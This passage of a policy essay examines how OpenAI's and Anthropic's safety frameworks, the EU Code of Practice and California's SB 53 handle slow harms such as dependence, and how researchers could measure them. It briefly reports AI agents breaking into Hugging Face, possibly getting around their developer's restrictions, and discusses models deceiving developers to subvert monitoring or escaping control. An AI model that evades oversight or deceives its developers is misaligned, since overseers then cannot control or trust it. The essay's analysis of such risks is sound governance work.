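OpenAI uses five criteria to decide what to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. New means that nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, without advanced AI. A harm meets the last criterion if people feel it as soon as it happens or if there is no feasible way to remedy it.

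Suppose a chatbot gives slightly bad financial advice that costs each of a billion users $20 a year. The total is $20 billion a year, or $200 billion over a decade, which is enough to be severe. But the harm fails the last criterion however large the total grows. It is not instantaneous, and it is probably not irremediable because the developer could stop it with an update.

Because of the word "or", a slow harm can qualify if nobody can undo it. Gradual disempowerment would qualify if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people would eventually be unable to regain control. But a slow harm usually looks remediable until quite late, so a developer that waited for proof of irreversibility would start tracking it after the best time to act.

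OpenAI would also require a slow harm to be measurable, meaning that tests of a model's capabilities closely track the potential for harm. Capability tests do not closely track the harm from dependence. The two mathematics tutors in the school trial used the same model, so a capability test would have given them the same score, even though one did more harm than the other.

The criterion still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. On 1 September, however, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used it to classify Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. No finished replacement seems to have appeared by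 early December. Because the revision followed a break-in by OpenAI's own models, the company may well strengthen its rules on misaligned agents, but it has less reason to reconsider slow harms.

### Whether the scope should be wider

Companies use safety frameworks partly to decide when to hold a model back, so they need test results before release. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon might take weeks, but nobody can find out before release whether a model will make people dependent over two years. A developer could still add dependence to its list of risks, but it would be promising to act on a result it did not have.

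A short list of risks also lets developers make stronger commitments. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announces a sharper focus along with stricter requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, rather than cover every obligation the company has. Severity is another reason to keep the list short, since an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, whereas trials of dependence on AI have so far found lower test scores.

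Clear thresholds are harder to defend as a reason. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does look precise, and dependence has no comparable threshold. One way for AI to cross Anthropic's threshold is to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years did before. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

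Judging whether a model has crossed such a threshold, however, takes considerable discretion. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its earlier threshold for AI research, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". In its current policy, the company says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

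If informed judgement is good enough for assessing automated research, dependence cannot be left out only because it is hard to measure. The argument that it is less severe still holds, at least until someone shows that dependence or homogenization can do damage on a comparable scale.

A framework with a narrow scope can leave out serious risks, such as persuasion. Under the first version of OpenAI's framework, a model reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category because persuasion did not fit its new criteria and, in its view, needed a society-wide response. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem, but argues that no society could cope with a model at the Critical level. He thinks developers should track risks "long before they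 become problems". He also asked OpenAI's model o3 to assess the company's reasoning. Its response described the reasoning as coherent but unconvincing and included a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category.

That recommendation suggests a compromise. OpenAI already has research categories for risks that it studies without setting thresholds. A developer could put dependence and homogenization in such a category, measure them regularly and publish the results, without promising to stop a release at any particular figure. The developer would still base decisions on the narrow list, but there would be a record if the slow harms grew.

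### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the companies' frameworks. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to those models' high-impact capabilities, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A harm that depends on hundreds of millions of people using the same model fits the criterion of reach well.

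The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

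Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control includes risks from misaligned models, so the Code can cover hazards that originate in the model even when no user is malicious.

The Code has already widened the range of risks OpenAI covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements, sets risk tiers for the same four risks as the Code. One of them is manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework a year earlier. But the Code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, which may not cover flattery that no one planned.

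Signatories also have to consider risks beyond the four risks. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health and to democratic processes, which could cover severe dependence or a loss of independent political judgement. A developer could reasonably argue for leaving dependence out, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and people can also become attached to companion apps that run on much weaker ones. Others could reply that the most advanced models are the ones people trust with their decisions. The Commission may eventually have to decide whether dependence counts.

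After release, signatories must monitor their models for information about systemic risks. The Code suggests many methods, including user feedback, monitoring of public forums, privacy-preserving analysis of records and cooperation with academic researchers, but lets each company choose which to use. A company that relied mainly on user feedback would tend to miss harms from model behavior that users enjoy.

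### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send summaries of those internal assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. SB 53 addresses internal deployment more directly than the EU Code, whose duties apply to models that companies put on the European market.

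Its definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower than the EU's definition of systemic risk. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident". In that incident, the model must also help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The chatbot with bad financial advice would cause $1 billion in losses in less than three weeks, but this would not qualify because the total comes from a billion small losses rather than one incident. Dependence and homogenization would not qualify either, however widespread they became.

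Developers have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most types of incident listed in the law require actual injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

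It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would meet that test. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking, but not to see whether agents would get around OpenAI's own restrictions, so it is debatable whether the exclusion applies. A more basic weakness is that the deadline runs from discovery, so a company that doesn't notice an incident has no deadline until it discovers it. Anthropic did not notice the January break-in for seven months.

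SB 53 resembles the companies' policies because it drew on them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This gave lawmakers rules that developers already knew how to follow, but it also led SB 53 to concentrate on sudden catastrophes, as the frameworks do. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents because the law's definition of catastrophic risk differs from Anthropic's.

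### Considering a risk and measuring it

A developer could comply with the EU Code by writing a paragraph explaining that it had considered dependence and did not find it systemic. It would have to justify this conclusion to the Commission's AI Office, but it would not have to test any users. The Code requires developers to run evaluations and estimate the probability and severity of harm only for the four listed risks and any others they judge systemic themselves. The estimates can be qualitative, so "unlikely but serious" could be enough.

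SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk but does not prescribe a measurement. Developers can face penalties of up to $1 million for breaking their own published rules, which gives a cautious company some reason to promise less.

A duty to measure would specify a quantity, a group of people and a date. For example, a regulator could require a chatbot provider to test twice a year how well a random sample of its regular users write or calculate without AI, and to publish the scores. California's SB 243, a separate law on companion chatbots, contains a small duty of this kind. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This requires them to collect data rather than only consider the risk, but the count will be hard to interpret because it rises both when more users are in danger and when a company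 gets better at recognising them.

Developers' own proposals for new laws concentrate on problems other than homogenization. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the pace of development. Such legislation would make it much easier for outsiders to check for hazards that come from the models themselves. It would cover homogenization only if lawmakers included it in the risk assessments.

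### Evidence that a developer cannot gather alone

Even a developer with a strict duty to measure would lack some of the evidence. It cannot see what people ask its competitors' chatbots. It may know that a student asked for an essay but not how the student did in the exam, and it may not know whether a company's staff can still do their jobs during an outage. It also has no records of people who don't use AI, who matter as a comparison group and because AI can affect them directly. If employers come to expect cover letters polished by a chatbot, applicants who write their own may lose out without appearing in any transcript.

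**Outside review** can reveal evidence that a company has not made public. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence were withheld, but they cannot check that evidence themselves.

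Reviewers with this access could examine internal agents and evaluations, where the incidents of 2026 began, but they would see only one company, and only from the inside. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in the technology looking safe. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators.

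Incident databases collect cases from every developer. The best known, the AI Incident Database, takes submissions from the public and groups news reports about the same event. Researchers can use it to learn that a type of failure has happened and how. But it misses most of the incidents that people describe on X, and neither source can be used to calculate how often failures occur. Each entry also has to be a specific event, such as an agent deleting a company's files, so the database has no place for harms that build up gradually, such as a country's essays becoming too similar.

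Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries of the incident reports it receives. These may include incidents that never reached the news. They will not include slow harms, because companies do not have to report them.

Surveys that sample the public at random can reach people who use a rival company's chatbot or none. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how AI would affect various human abilities. 53% expected it to worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 16% expected an improvement. But these answers are predictions about other people, and people can be quite wrong about how AI affects even their own thinking. A survey that followed the same people for years and gave them short tasks to do without AI would be much more useful, though also much more expensive.

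Access to usage records gives researchers more detail about behaviour. Anthropic's pilot in spring 2026 let outsiders ask about things the company might not have thought of. But the data came only from Anthropic, which gave access voluntarily and so chose who received it. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to certain data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but the Code of Practice creates no similar right to chatbot records.

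Researchers can get around some of these limits by asking users for data instead of companies. A study could recruit students at several schools, ask them to donate their chat histories from every AI provider they use, and compare their exam results with those of classmates who don't use AI. The dataset would then cover rival providers, outcomes and non-users. The study's main weakness would be its reliance on volunteers, because students who have chatbots write their essays have an obvious reason not to share their chats.
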